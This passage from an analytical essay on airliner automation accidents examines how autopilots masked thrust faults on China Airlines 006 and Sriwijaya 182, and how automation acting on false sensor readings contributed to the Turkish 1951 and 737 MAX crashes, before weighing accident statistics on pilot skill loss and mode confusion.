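| 14:39:48 | Level | The heading is 046°, short of the intended 075° |
| 14:39:59 | 24° left | The wheel is still 19° to the right |
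| 14:40:03 | 37° left | The bank angle warning sounds |
| 14:40:05 | More than 45° left | The autopilot disconnects, and the wheel moves left |

The aircraft had a device for this problem. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 737-300, -400, and -500 Series Airplanes* (2000) had ordered new autothrottle computers after reports of thrust levers slowly moving apart in flight. The new computers included a monitor that disconnects the autothrottle if the engines' calculated thrust differs and the spoilers are raised by at least 2.5 degrees, a sign that the autopilot is making a large correction to stop a roll.

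Boeing calculated that the spoiler angle was 3.7 degrees at 14:39:40, so the monitor should have acted then, but it acted 30 seconds later, after the crew had lost control. KNKT thought the computer had probably been receiving too low a value for the spoiler angle, but could not establish why. Sriwijaya had never checked the adjustment of the spoiler sensor, because nothing had required it to.

Peter Lemme, a former Boeing engineer who led thrust management work on other Boeing types, argues in Satcom Guru's *SJ182 A Sequence to Tragedy* (2022) that the crew would have kept control if the monitor had acted on time. He is probably right, because the levers would have stopped moving apart while the aircraft was still banked to the right. But the existing thrust imbalance would have remained until a pilot corrected it.

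When the bank angle warning sounded, the captain was probably looking at the panel to set a new altitude of 13,000 feet. Two seconds later he pressed the trim switch, which disconnected the autopilot. He then turned the wheel to the left for four seconds, which made the roll worse. KNKT suggested that he had felt the wheel deflected to the right and, without checking the attitude display, assumed that the aircraft was banking too far that way. Nobody moved the thrust levers until nine seconds after the autothrottle had disconnected. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the aircraft never got above about 10,900 feet, about a third of the height the 747 had lost before its crew recovered.

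### What each crew could have noticed

The China Airlines crew had more time and knew more about the cause. They knew which engine had failed, and an experienced 747 captain should have known what a dead outer engine does to the aircraft, particularly as it slows down. But the heading changed by only about 4 degrees in the first three minutes and the wings stayed nearly level. In the cockpit, only the airspeed and the control wheel showed that the situation was getting worse, and the wheel was not part of the captain's normal instrument scan.

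The Sriwijaya crew had more signs of trouble but no alert that anything had failed. The thrust levers were visibly apart, the engine gauges showed different readings, and the attitude display showed the aircraft rolling out of its right bank. But the crew had only 15 seconds between wings level and the bank angle warning, and cloud had probably hidden the horizon. The 737's control wheel was also misleading. It was turned right during what was supposed to be a right turn, so a pilot glancing at it could easily have thought all was well, even though it should have returned to neutral once the turn was established. On the 747, the wheel was turned left while the aircraft flew straight, which would have looked wrong to anyone who noticed it.

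KNKT called this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that fits what one believes and disregard what does not. It also thought that automation complacency might have reduced the pilots' monitoring. Investigators use "complacency" to mean that pilots monitor less actively because they trust the automation, which does not imply that they were lazy or indifferent.

The evidence for complacency on Flight 182 is mostly that the pilots missed the signs, so using complacency to explain why they missed them is circular. The cockpit voice recorder was little help, because a loud tone drowned out the area microphone and the captain's voice was audible only when the first officer's headset picked it up. KNKT could not determine what the pilots were doing during the 17 seconds when the aircraft went from a right bank to a left one. Just afterwards they were changing their altimeter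 setting and answering a new clearance, so ordinary cockpit work may explain part of the lapse.

Simulator trials suggest that the crew could have caught the problem, but not that they missed it because they trusted the automation. Pilots in Jakarta had enough time to recognise that the aircraft was leaving its path. But pilots there and in Las Vegas did not notice the split levers until they scanned the engine instruments. Pilots taking part in an accident investigation are also likely to be expecting trouble.

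### A fault that kept coming back

The automation had hidden the lever fault before. Flight data showed seven earlier thrust lever splits on the same aircraft. According to Satcom Guru, in five of them the right-hand lever freed itself without either pilot noticing, so those crews had nothing to report.

The other two crews did notice. On 15 March 2020 the first officer found that the aircraft would not turn right, disconnected the autopilot and turned by hand. The captain, who was also flying on the day of the crash, then saw that the left-hand lever was at idle. On 7 January 2021, two days before the crash, another crew noticed uneven fuel use, found the levers apart and realigned them. Neither crew reported the problem.

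The accident had as much to do with maintenance as with pilot monitoring. Pilots had reported other autothrottle problems 65 times since 2013, according to maintenance logs described in TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022). In 48 per cent of cases, engineers cleaned electrical connectors, ran the computer's built-in test, found no faults and stopped looking. Eight pilot reports described a right-hand lever that was slow to respond or hard to move, but the engineers did not examine the mechanical linkage these reports pointed to.

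KNKT also found weaknesses in upset training, which teaches pilots to recover from extreme attitudes. Indonesia had made it compulsory in 2017, after the loss of AirAsia 8501. According to Reuters' *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022), the regulator did not update the requirement when the UN's aviation body said in 2018 that the training should also cover prevention. AviationPros' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash* reports that KNKT judged Sriwijaya's training "inadequate" and that Indonesia now requires detailed upset recovery training for all airline pilots. In 1985, China Airlines did not require training in unusual attitudes, and the NTSB found that the major US airlines had similar simulator programmes.

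Such training might have helped both captains read their attitude displays correctly and roll the right way. It would have helped them less in noticing the trouble earlier, while the autopilot was still holding the wings at the angle the pilots expected.

### Does automation now report how hard it is working?

To counter camouflage, Bainbridge proposed that automation monitor the variables it controls for unusual movements, and she thought automatic systems should fail obviously. Some newer airliners apply this idea to roll control. The *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* describes an amber message, ROLL/YAW ASYMMETRY, that appears when the autopilot is using 75 per cent of its roll authority. At 100 per cent the message changes to ROLL AUTHORITY, and a voice repeats the words. The system is standard on the 737 MAX and optional on late versions of the previous 737 generation, according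 to Flaps 2 Approach's *Roll Command Alerting System (RCAS)*.

With the same thresholds, the China Airlines crew would have received the first message by 10:13:10, at least 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. The voice alert would have sounded at 10:13:43, while the wings were still almost level. On Flight 182, the right aileron was at 5.8 degrees at 14:39:40, just past the autopilot's limit, which KNKT put at 5.75 degrees. A voice alert would probably have sounded at least 23 seconds before the bank angle warning.

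That would have given both crews useful time, although the words "roll authority" do not indicate which way to turn the wheel or which lever to move. An alert also spares designers from choosing between an autopilot that disconnects early, forcing a sudden takeover, and one that silently continues to its limit, leaving pilots with an aircraft that is badly out of balance. After an alert, the autopilot can keep flying while the pilots look for the cause.

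US regulators were considering the problem long before the 2021 crash. The FAA (1999) asked an advisory group to review the autopilot rule after its human factors team had identified hazardous out-of-trim conditions. *SE032* lists design goals from a US industry safety programme, including telling the crew when the aircraft's response differs significantly from the autopilot's commands. This goal is weaker than Bainbridge's proposal. On China Airlines 006, the response differed little from the commands until the autopilot had used all its roll control.

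The changes that followed the 2021 crash dealt mainly with the thrust monitor:

- The FAA (2021) issued a directive after Boeing reported that the autothrottle computer might not detect a broken wire to the flap sensor, which the monitor also relies on. KNKT later concluded that this fault was unlikely to have been present on Flight 182.
- In 2022 the FAA ordered repeated tests of the autothrottle computer on the 737-300, -400 and -500. FlightGlobal explained that the monitor could not detect a failure of its own spoiler sensor.
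- In a directive that took effect in January 2025, the FAA required changes to 110 US-registered 737-300s and -400s. On these aircraft, normal variation in how mechanics adjust the flight controls could keep the spoilers from rising far enough to trigger the monitor. The FAA put the cost of the basic work at no more than $850 per aircraft.

Sriwijaya also began checking its flight data for uneven thrust, which could reveal a sticking lever even if no pilot noticed it. These measures make it more likely that the monitor will work or that engineers will find the fault. But the 2022 and 2025 requirements do not give pilots of these older 737s an alert that the autopilot is running out of roll control.

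## What happens when the automation acts on a false sensor reading?

On the China Airlines and Sriwijaya flights, a mechanical fault made the thrust uneven, and the autopilot's corrections masked it. In three other accidents, all involving Boeing 737s, the engines, the flight controls and the computers that moved them worked normally, but a single sensor gave a false reading. The automation responded as designed, but for a situation the aircraft was not in. In each case, a matching sensor on the other side of the aircraft was working.

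### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 from Istanbul was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport with 135 people aboard. The first officer, who was flying, had about 4,000 hours in the Turkish air force but was on his 17th supervised airline flight. The captain was instructing him, and a third pilot sat behind them to catch anything they missed. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to the left-hand radio altimeter.

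A radio altimeter measures height above the ground by timing a radio echo. The left-hand one showed minus 8 feet on the captain's display, but the right-hand one was correct. The manufacturer suggested that the signal might have passed straight from one antenna to the other, which would look like an almost instant echo. Investigators never found a definite cause.

The autothrottle took its height from the left-hand altimeter and would switch to the right-hand one only if the left-hand system detected a fault in itself. The system detected no fault because minus 8 was within its design range, and its computer labelled the reading as usable. The autothrottle on this aircraft did not compare the two altimeters. The first officer's autopilot used the right-hand altimeter, so it was still flying the approach while the autothrottle was carrying out the landing.

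The pilots' manuals and training did not explain this arrangement. It dated from the original 737, whose designers gave priority to the captain's side. The crew knew something was wrong with a radio altimeter. False landing gear warnings had sounded during the descent, and the captain and the safety pilot both mentioned the altimeter. But with the right-hand autopilot on, they had no reason to think a fault on the left would affect the thrust.

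### Why three pilots missed the falling speed

Controllers brought the aircraft onto the runway's centreline at 2,000 feet, about 170 feet above the glide slope. To reach it, the crew selected a descent of 1,400 feet a minute. This met the last condition for retard flare, a mode that closes the throttles just before touchdown, when the radio height is below 27 feet. The thrust levers moved to idle, and the word RETARD replaced the speed mode on both pilots' displays.

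For about 75 seconds, the crew would have expected idle thrust, because they were trying to descend and slow down at the same time. After they set the flaps for landing, at about 900 feet, the levers should have moved forward again, but they stayed where they were, which was the only sign they gave that something was wrong. The autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the glide slope, and at 750 feet the speed fell below its target of 144 knots.

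The stick shaker started 24 seconds later, at 460 feet. During that time the captain was reading out the landing checklist, the first officer was answering, and the safety pilot was telling the cabin crew to sit down. The crew had just spent nine seconds arming the speedbrakes, because the altimeter fault had switched on an amber warning light next to the normal green one. When the captain called "500 feet", the same display showed an airspeed of about 125 knots.

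In that weather, Turkish Airlines required crews to go around unless they had finished the checklist and stabilized the approach by 1,000 feet. The captain continued, as most crews do in that situation. The rule exists partly to leave pilots free to watch the speed at this stage, so following it would have protected the flight even though nobody understood the altimeter fault.

The first officer responded to the stick shaker within a second, pushing the control column and the thrust levers forward. The captain then took over, and the first officer apparently let go. The autothrottle, still in its "retard flare" mode, pulled the levers back to idle. One pilot disconnected it, but the levers stayed at idle for another seven seconds. By the time the captain selected full thrust, the aircraft had stalled at about 400 feet, and recovering from a stall takes 500 to 800 feet. It crashed in a field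 short of the runway, killing nine people, including all three pilots. In simulator tests, applying full thrust immediately saved the aircraft.

The captain had last practised recovering from an approaching stall when he qualified on the 737 about 13 years earlier. The first officer had practised it a few months before. European rules did not require airlines to repeat the exercise, so the captain's slow response could well reflect lost skill. But by then, a design fault and a lapse in monitoring had already left him with very little height.

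### What Boeing knew about the altimeters

Boeing had considered this fault in 2004, after an airline reported two cases in which false height readings had put the autothrottle into retard flare mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing decided it was not a safety problem, because it was unlikely to happen at low height and pilots had enough warnings to step in.

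Boeing's records from 1999 to 2008 contain seven reports of false heights that triggered retard flare in about 44 million flight hours, or one per 6.3 million hours. But dividing by total flight time understates the risk, because the mode can engage only during an approach. If the approach takes five minutes of a two-hour flight, the rate is one per 260,000 hours of approach, approximately. The Dutch Safety Board made the same general point.

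Many cases also went unreported. The accident aircraft had recorded 148 false heights in its previous 1,143 flights. Two of them set off retard flare on earlier flights shortly before the crash, but those crews landed safely and did not report the problem. This partly supports Boeing, since pilots usually did notice in time, but the missing reports meant that Boeing was judging the risk from a fraction of the cases.

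From 2006, new 737s had software that compared the two altimeters and was meant to block retard flare if their readings differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not use it. After the crash, Boeing advised crews to monitor their instruments carefully. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Dutch investigators, Dekker (2009) classed the accident as an automation surprise. A passage quoted in *NYT*, a thread on a pilots' forum, criticises manufacturers for telling pilots to "mistrust their machine and to stare harder at it" while leaving the single point of failure in place.

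Albright complains that the Dutch investigators blamed Boeing and mentioned the crew "as if they were bystanders". That is a little unfair, because the official conclusion cites failures to monitor the airspeed and to carry out the stall recovery correctly. But Albright is right that the pilots needed to look at the airspeed to save the aircraft and did not need to understand the altimeter.

### What was MCAS for?

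In 2017 Boeing began delivering the 737 MAX, which has larger engines mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s. At high angles of attack, the engine housings produce lift that helps raise the nose. Certification rules require that the pilot have to pull steadily harder on the controls as the aircraft approaches a stall, and the engines weakened that effect. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, or tailplane.

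According to KNKT's report on Lion Air Flight 610, the original version of MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. On each flight, one of the aircraft's two flight control computers ran MCAS, using only the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side. If the measured angle was above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for several seconds. A pilot could interrupt or reverse this with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS acted again.

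The designers assumed pilots would use the trim switches to bring the aircraft fully back into balance each time. If pilots fell short, the next activation would start from an already nose-down position.

On other 737s, pulling back on the control column stops the stabilizer from moving nose-down. Boeing also disabled this safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work when a pilot was pulling back. A 737 pilot who pulled back expecting the stabilizer to stop would find that it kept moving. The remaining defence was a pair of switches near the thrust levers that cut power to the trim motor, after which the pilots had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

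The flight manual and pilot training did not mention MCAS. Many pilots also had no direct indication that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had intended every MAX to show an AOA DISAGREE message, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20 per cent of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020.

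### The crew who regained control

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left-hand angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, but their installation test did not reveal the error. That evening the aircraft took off for Jakarta with 182 passengers.

The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground and continued for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. The two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed because the computers use angle of attack to calculate both. The captain gave control to the first officer, then compared both pilots' displays with the standby instrument and concluded that his own were wrong. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat then noticed that the aircraft was descending. The first officer said the controls were too heavy to hold.

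After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain treated the problem as a runaway stabilizer, a fault that 737 pilots have a checklist for, and cut the stabilizer's power with the cutout switches. When he later turned the power back on, the stabilizer started moving again, so he turned the power off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

The crew solved the problem without knowing that MCAS existed, which is the best evidence that an ordinary crew could do so. The captain knew that engineers had just replaced the sensor, and he had time to watch because he had handed over the controls. There was also a third pilot to help. Even with these advantages, they needed three MCAS activations to work out what to do.

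KNKT called the crew's decision to continue to Jakarta with the stick shaker running highly unusual. In the technical log, the captain recorded the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light, but left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches. His separate safety report said that the trim had been running in the wrong direction. Lion Air's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft had crashed.

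### Lion Air 610

The same aircraft took off from Jakarta for Pangkal Pinang at 6:20 a.m. on 29 October with 189 people aboard. The captain, 31, had about 6,000 flying hours, and the first officer, 41, had about 5,200. Within a minute the stick shaker had activated, and the pilots had a false take-off configuration warning, an automatic brake warning, and disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. As far as they knew, they had an airspeed problem, and the captain asked for the memorised first steps of the unreliable airspeed procedure.

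The first officer did not carry them out, and took more than three and a half minutes to find the checklist, although it was listed on the handbook's front cover. Meanwhile the crew raised the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for about 10 seconds, and the captain asked for the flaps to be extended again. Extending them stopped MCAS, but there is no sign that the crew linked the flaps to the stabilizer movement. They raised the flaps again at 6:25.

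Over the next five minutes MCAS activated 21 times. The captain trimmed the nose back up each time, usually for three to seven seconds, and kept the aircraft at around 5,000 feet. He was also dealing with the stick shaker and repeated heading changes from air traffic controllers, while the first officer worked through a checklist that could not fix the problem. At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over, and KNKT's timeline includes no warning about the trim.

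The table follows the stabilizer on the cockpit's trim scale, where 0 is fully nose-down.

| Time | Trim input | Position afterwards | Pull on first officer's column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | Automatic, nose-down for 8 seconds | 3.4, from 5.4 | Not given |
| 6:31:08 | First officer, nose-up for 1 second | 3.5 | Not given |
| 6:31:15 | MCAS, nose-down for about 3 seconds | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 6:31:19 | First officer, nose-up for 4 seconds | 3.4 | Not given |
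| 6:31:27 | MCAS, nose-down for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 6:31:36 | First officer, nose-up for 2 seconds | 1.3 | Not given |
| 6:31:43 | MCAS, nose-down for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |

In 47 seconds, the automatic trim moved the stabilizer 5.7 units nose-down, and the first officer moved it back only 0.6. He pulled hard on the column, but as at Nagoya, the elevators could not overcome the stabilizer. The aircraft dived into the sea at more than 10,000 feet a minute, killing everyone aboard.

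### Ethiopian Airlines 302

In November 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin and the FAA issued an emergency directive. Both warned that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim and told crews to use the runaway stabilizer procedure. Neither named MCAS, but Boeing described the system to airlines in a separate message a few days later.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a 737 MAX, took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people aboard. Shortly afterwards, the left angle-of-attack sensor read 74.5 degrees and the right one 15.3. The captain's stick shaker started, and the two pilots' displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The crew engaged the autopilot, which kept MCAS inactive, but the autopilot disconnected about half a minute later.

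Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau Preliminary Report* (2019) describes a crew who recognised the trim problem much faster than Lion Air's. About 35 seconds after MCAS first acted, the first officer called for the cutout switches and the captain agreed. By then, MCAS had acted twice and the pilots had only partly reversed its effect. With power to the trim motor cut, they had to correct the rest by hand with the trim wheel, and the first officer reported that it was not working.

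The likely reason was speed. The engines were still at roughly take-off thrust, and the aircraft accelerated past its limit of 340 knots. Air loads on the tail grow with the square of speed, so they are about 85 per cent higher at 340 knots than at 250. The captain was also pulling back on the column, so the elevators added to the load on the mechanism that the wheel has to turn.

The recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim switches near the end of the flight, so the crew had apparently restored the power. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down again. The aircraft dived into the ground about six minutes after take-off, and nobody survived.

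### Could better pilots have saved the aircraft?

In September 2019, William Langewiesche, a journalist and former professional pilot, argued in the *New York Times Magazine* that both crews had failed at basic airmanship. He wrote that pilots did not need to know about MCAS because its effect was a runaway trim, and any competent 737 pilot should have used the cutout switches. He blamed fast-growing airlines that produced pilots who could follow procedures but had little feel for flying.

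The crew from Denpasar are the strongest evidence for this, and Lion Air's training records also support it. Instructors had noted that Flight 610's first officer struggled to control the aircraft manually, misunderstood how to recover from a stall and had failed to identify a checklist. If he had trimmed as much as the captain had, the aircraft would probably have stayed airborne longer.

US and French investigators disagreed with their Ethiopian counterparts about the cause of the Flight 302 crash. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), from Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, listed MCAS alone as the probable cause, as Flightradar24 noted in its summary. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments after the Ethiopians left them out. It agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but said the crew could have recovered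 by following the procedures in place at the time. France's BEA said the crew had coordinated poorly and acted inadequately even before MCAS first activated. The NTSB (2023) later disputed several other findings, including that an electrical fault had caused the false reading. It thought a bird had probably broken the sensor.

This criticism has some merit. The stick shaker had been on for more than a minute before MCAS acted, and the unreliable airspeed procedure called for turning off the autothrottle and reducing thrust, which would have slowed the aircraft and made it easier to trim by hand. Boeing's bulletin also noted that pilots could use the electric trim to balance the aircraft before cutting power to it, which this crew did only in part. But they had to remember that note while the stick shaker was going and the nose was dropping.

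Critics of Langewiesche thought his argument underestimated how confusing the emergency was. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, had tried the accident scenario in a simulator. In a letter to the magazine, he wrote that the emergency did not look like a typical runaway stabilizer, because it began as an airspeed and altitude problem that hid what MCAS was doing. MCAS also stopped whenever a pilot trimmed, whereas pilots expect a runaway to keep going. The 737's trim wheels also often turn by themselves in manual flight, because another system adjusts the stabilizer as the speed changes.

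### How quickly did Boeing expect pilots to react?

The Dutch Safety Board explains that regulators will approve a system whose failure affects other systems if pilots get a clear and timely warning and can deal with the problem. The pilots' response is then part of the safety case, so overestimating how well they will respond can make a weak design look acceptable.

Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and begin to counter it within about four seconds. It therefore classed the failure as "major", a category mild enough to allow the system to depend on a single sensor. KNKT found that the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but were wrong.

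In its September 2019 safety recommendations, the NTSB identified a flaw in Boeing's simulator tests, which reproduced the stabilizer's movement but not the false sensor reading that would cause it. The test pilots therefore didn't have to deal with the stick shaker, disagreeing airspeeds or competing checklists. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider all the alerts that a failure would set off and how they would affect the pilots' response.

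In its final report in 2020, the House transportation committee found that Boeing had evidence against its own assumption. A Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and had judged the result catastrophic. One slow response does not prove that most pilots would fail, but it was a good reason to run more trials with airline crews, because test pilots are more skilled than average and expect things to go wrong.

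Only three crews are known to have met this failure in service, and two of them lost the aircraft. Three cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate precisely, but the result compares badly with the 30 crews whose speed readings failed in cruise, of whom one lost control. A safety case can rely on pilots only if nearly all of them would succeed. The NTSB may therefore be right that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered, and Boeing may still have been wrong to count on it.

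The two sides disagree more about which standard to apply than about the facts. Langewiesche asked what a good pilot could have done, while the NTSB asked in its recommendations what a designer should expect from the full range of pilots. The NTSB's question is more useful for preventing accidents because a manufacturer cannot choose who will fly its aircraft. Still, the best pilots' success shows that training could have helped. Soerjanto Tjahjono, who chaired KNKT, told ANTARA that nine factors had contributed to the Lion Air crash and that removing any one of them might have prevented it.

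Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once for each false reading, and never moves the stabilizer farther than pilots can counteract with the column. Boeing said these changes, which don't depend on pilots reacting faster, would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident from recurring.

### Does MCAS fit the story of lost skill?

The MAX crashes are poor examples of pilots forgetting how to fly, although they are often cited as such. The usual concern is that pilots who rely on automation cannot cope when it stops. In these crashes, the pilots were flying by hand while automation they had not asked for repeatedly pushed the nose down. Lion Air's captain kept the aircraft under control for more than five minutes in these conditions, but he did not correctly understand the cause.

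This is also hard to call mode confusion in the usual sense, because the mode display did not show MCAS, so the pilots had nothing to misread. The Lion Air crew could not have forgotten how MCAS worked or neglected to practise handling it. The Ethiopian crew had a warning and a procedure, but Boeing and the FAA had not required them to practise the procedure in a simulator.

Vanderburgh's advice to step down a level when the automation becomes confusing would not have helped either. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off, so stepping down to manual flight allowed it to act. To disable MCAS, pilots had to cut power to the trim motor, which also took away the electric trim they needed to undo its changes.

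Some of the crews' difficulties involved ordinary flying skills. The Lion Air first officer pulled on the column when he needed to trim, and the Ethiopian crew let the speed build up. More practice at manual flying might have helped with both. But nobody has shown that these pilots once had the skills and lost them through using automation. The Lion Air first officer's training records show weaknesses going back to 2013, which suggests that he may never have learned some of these skills properly.

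## How much of the accident record do skill loss and automation confusion explain?

Flight 447, Asiana 214 and the two 737 MAX crashes are well known partly because automation played such a large role in them. They show how this kind of accident can happen, but not how often it does or how many crashes automation has prevented. Accident rates and larger collections of investigation reports give a better idea of both.

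### Fewer accidents with each generation

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts airliners into four generations by technology. The rates below are ten-year averages per million flights. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or leaves it too damaged to be worth repairing.

| Generation | In service from | Main advance | Fatal accidents | Hull losses | Ten years to |
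|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 | 4.48 | About 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 | 3.24 | About 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Map displays and the FMS | 0.14 | 0.44 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with flight envelope protection | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2025 |

Over their whole service lives, third-generation aircraft have had 87 per cent fewer fatal crashes into terrain per flight than the second generation. The fourth generation has had 91 per cent fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents than the third. Map displays, terrain warnings and envelope protection are meant to prevent these accidents, so they probably account for much of the reduction. Airbus' *Accident Rates*, a web summary, adds that fourth-generation aircraft have had no fatal loss-of-control accidents in the last decade. That decade began in 2016, so it excludes Flight 447 and AirAsia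 8501.

The comparison makes the newest aircraft look somewhat better than it should. Airbus, whose aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025, puts the 737 MAX in the third generation. Older aircraft also do different work. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved third-generation types: a regional jet that collided with a military helicopter, an MD-11 freighter that crashed on take-off and a 747 freighter that veered off a runway and killed two people in a ground vehicle. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists the freighters as 34 and 32 years old and reports that the MD-11 had lost an engine from its wing, which a newer flight deck would not have prevented.

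Much else improved over the same years. Boeing reports that the fatal accident rate was 60 per cent lower in 2016–2025 than in the previous decade, while departures rose by 22 per cent. Airbus also credits regulation, training in crew cooperation and airline-wide systems for managing safety. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group also cites more reliable engines, better simulators and shared safety data. Nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

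Neither manufacturer counts Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people, in its figures, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Boeing's table therefore still shows no hull losses for the 787.

Accident rates can fall even while pilots get worse at taking over, so these figures do not settle whether skills have declined.

### What investigators found in 26 accidents

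For its 2013 report, the working group reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents from around the world to find out what was still going wrong. It also used 734 reports from US pilots and controllers, observers' records of 9,155 ordinary flights, and interviews with 11 operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation. The group classified what investigators had written and did not reinvestigate the events. It accepted only final reports available by July 2009, so the review excluded Flight 447, Turkish Airlines 1951 and Asiana 214.

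More than 60 per cent of the 26 accident reports, or at least 16, identified a manual handling error. This figure can't be applied to all airline accidents, because the group chose accidents in which managing the flight path had played a part.

The group's definition of a handling error is also very broad. It covers straying from the intended height, track or speed while flying by hand, as well as wrong flap, speedbrake or thrust settings and missed taxiways. The errors in the accident reports included poor stall recoveries, raising the nose too early on take-off and overpowering an autopilot. By this standard, the crews at Cali, who left the speedbrakes out, and Nagoya, who pushed against the autopilot, both made handling errors, although neither crash was mainly a failure of hand-flying skill.

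The working group had much less evidence that skills were declining. Almost every group it interviewed mentioned a possible decline, but few could offer direct evidence, because airlines do not usually collect data on manual flying. The groups also disagreed about which skills manual flying requires and what level is adequate. Many trainers thought regular checks would not reveal the problem, since pilots know the hand-flown exercises in advance and may perform them well without being good at anything else. The interviews show widespread concern among people who knew the job, but they do not measure whether skills declined.

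The figures for automation confusion are no more reliable. The group's main text reports mode selection errors in seven accidents (27 per cent), but an appendix mentions only two, which may be kinds of error rather than accidents. The true number could also be higher than seven. The group warned that investigators may lack the data to identify mode errors, and a flight recorder stores how hard a pilot pulled on the controls but not which mode the pilot believed was active. Investigators are therefore likely to find handling errors more easily than confusion.

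Seven accidents involved overconfidence in the automation, and in three the pilots were reluctant to take over from it. In 15, reliance on automation had reduced the pilots' awareness of the situation. One accident can appear in all of these categories.

Handling errors also tended to occur in the same accidents as other problems:

- difficulty flying by hand after the automation had been in control
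- poor coordination between the pilots, and failure to check each other's inputs
- inadequate training or knowledge
- automation whose behaviour the pilots could not see or did not understand.

Skill and confusion are therefore often parts of the same accident, as they were on Asiana 214. But with only 26 accidents, common problems will often coincide by chance. Coordination problems also appeared in at least 16 accidents. Two unrelated problems that each affected 16 of the 26 would be expected to occur together in

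16 × 16 ÷ 26 ≈ 10

accidents. The group's analysis can suggest which problems to study together, but it cannot show that one caused another.

### The crews who coped

Accident reports leave out the flights on which pilots made the same mistakes and landed safely. The working group could partly correct for this because observers had watched ordinary flights from the cockpit. The observers rated the crew's management of the automation as poor or marginal on about 10 per cent of flights during take-off and climb, and about 12 per cent during descent and landing. Trouble with modes contributed to more than 40 per cent of those poor ratings.

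On these figures, about 115,000 flights in every million include a poorly managed descent or landing. Fatal accidents were already well below one per million flights, so nearly all of those flights must have ended safely. Observers also found that 63 per cent of automation errors had no consequences, and that crews caught about half of them before they led to anything else. Mode confusion is evidently common, but it usually causes a crash only when combined with other factors.

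Another comparison is with the 20 major incidents, which were serious enough for a formal investigation but did not meet the definition of an accident. In many of them, the crew had dealt successfully with a failure. The counts below come from the group's percentages.

| What investigators reported | Accidents (of 26) | Major incidents (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on automation reduced the pilots' awareness | 15 | 8 |
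| Pilots were out of the control loop | 14 | 10 |
| Training was inadequate | 13 | 6 |
| Automation behaved unexpectedly | 12 | 12 |
| Pilots did not understand the automation well enough | 9 | 6 |
| Pilots were overconfident in the automation | 7 | 3 |
| Equipment malfunctioned | 4 | At least 11 |

Pilots are "out of the control loop" when they are not involved enough in the flight to be ready to take over, the condition Bainbridge described. This was about as common in the incidents as in the accidents, so many crews recovered from it. Inadequate training and overconfidence were more common in the accidents, but only by a few cases. The two groups are also hard to compare because investigators had picked many of the incidents for an unusual malfunction.

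Malfunctions are the clearest example of how much accident reports leave out. Observers recorded one on about 20 per cent of ordinary flights. If that rate still held in 2025, when Airbus counted 35.2 million flights, crews dealt with malfunctions on about seven million of them. Most would have been minor, and nearly all went unnoticed outside the airline.

Some were serious. In 2005, the software on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 near Perth accepted data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and the aircraft pitched up violently. The crew regained control and returned to Perth, although the manuals did not tell them how to respond. This was the same type of failure as on the 737 MAX, with automation acting on a false reading, but here the pilots prevented any deaths. The working group concluded that the aviation system is designed to rely on pilots in this way, and that very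 few data sources record their successes.

Estimating how often pilots fail also requires counting the cases where they succeed, as investigators did for crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise.

### Leonidov's 41 cases

A more recent count covers only loss of control. Leonidov, whose training schedule relied on doubtful decay rates, reviewed safety reports from 2010 to 2024, identified 73 loss-of-control events, and found a "manual skill factor" in 41 of them (56 per cent).

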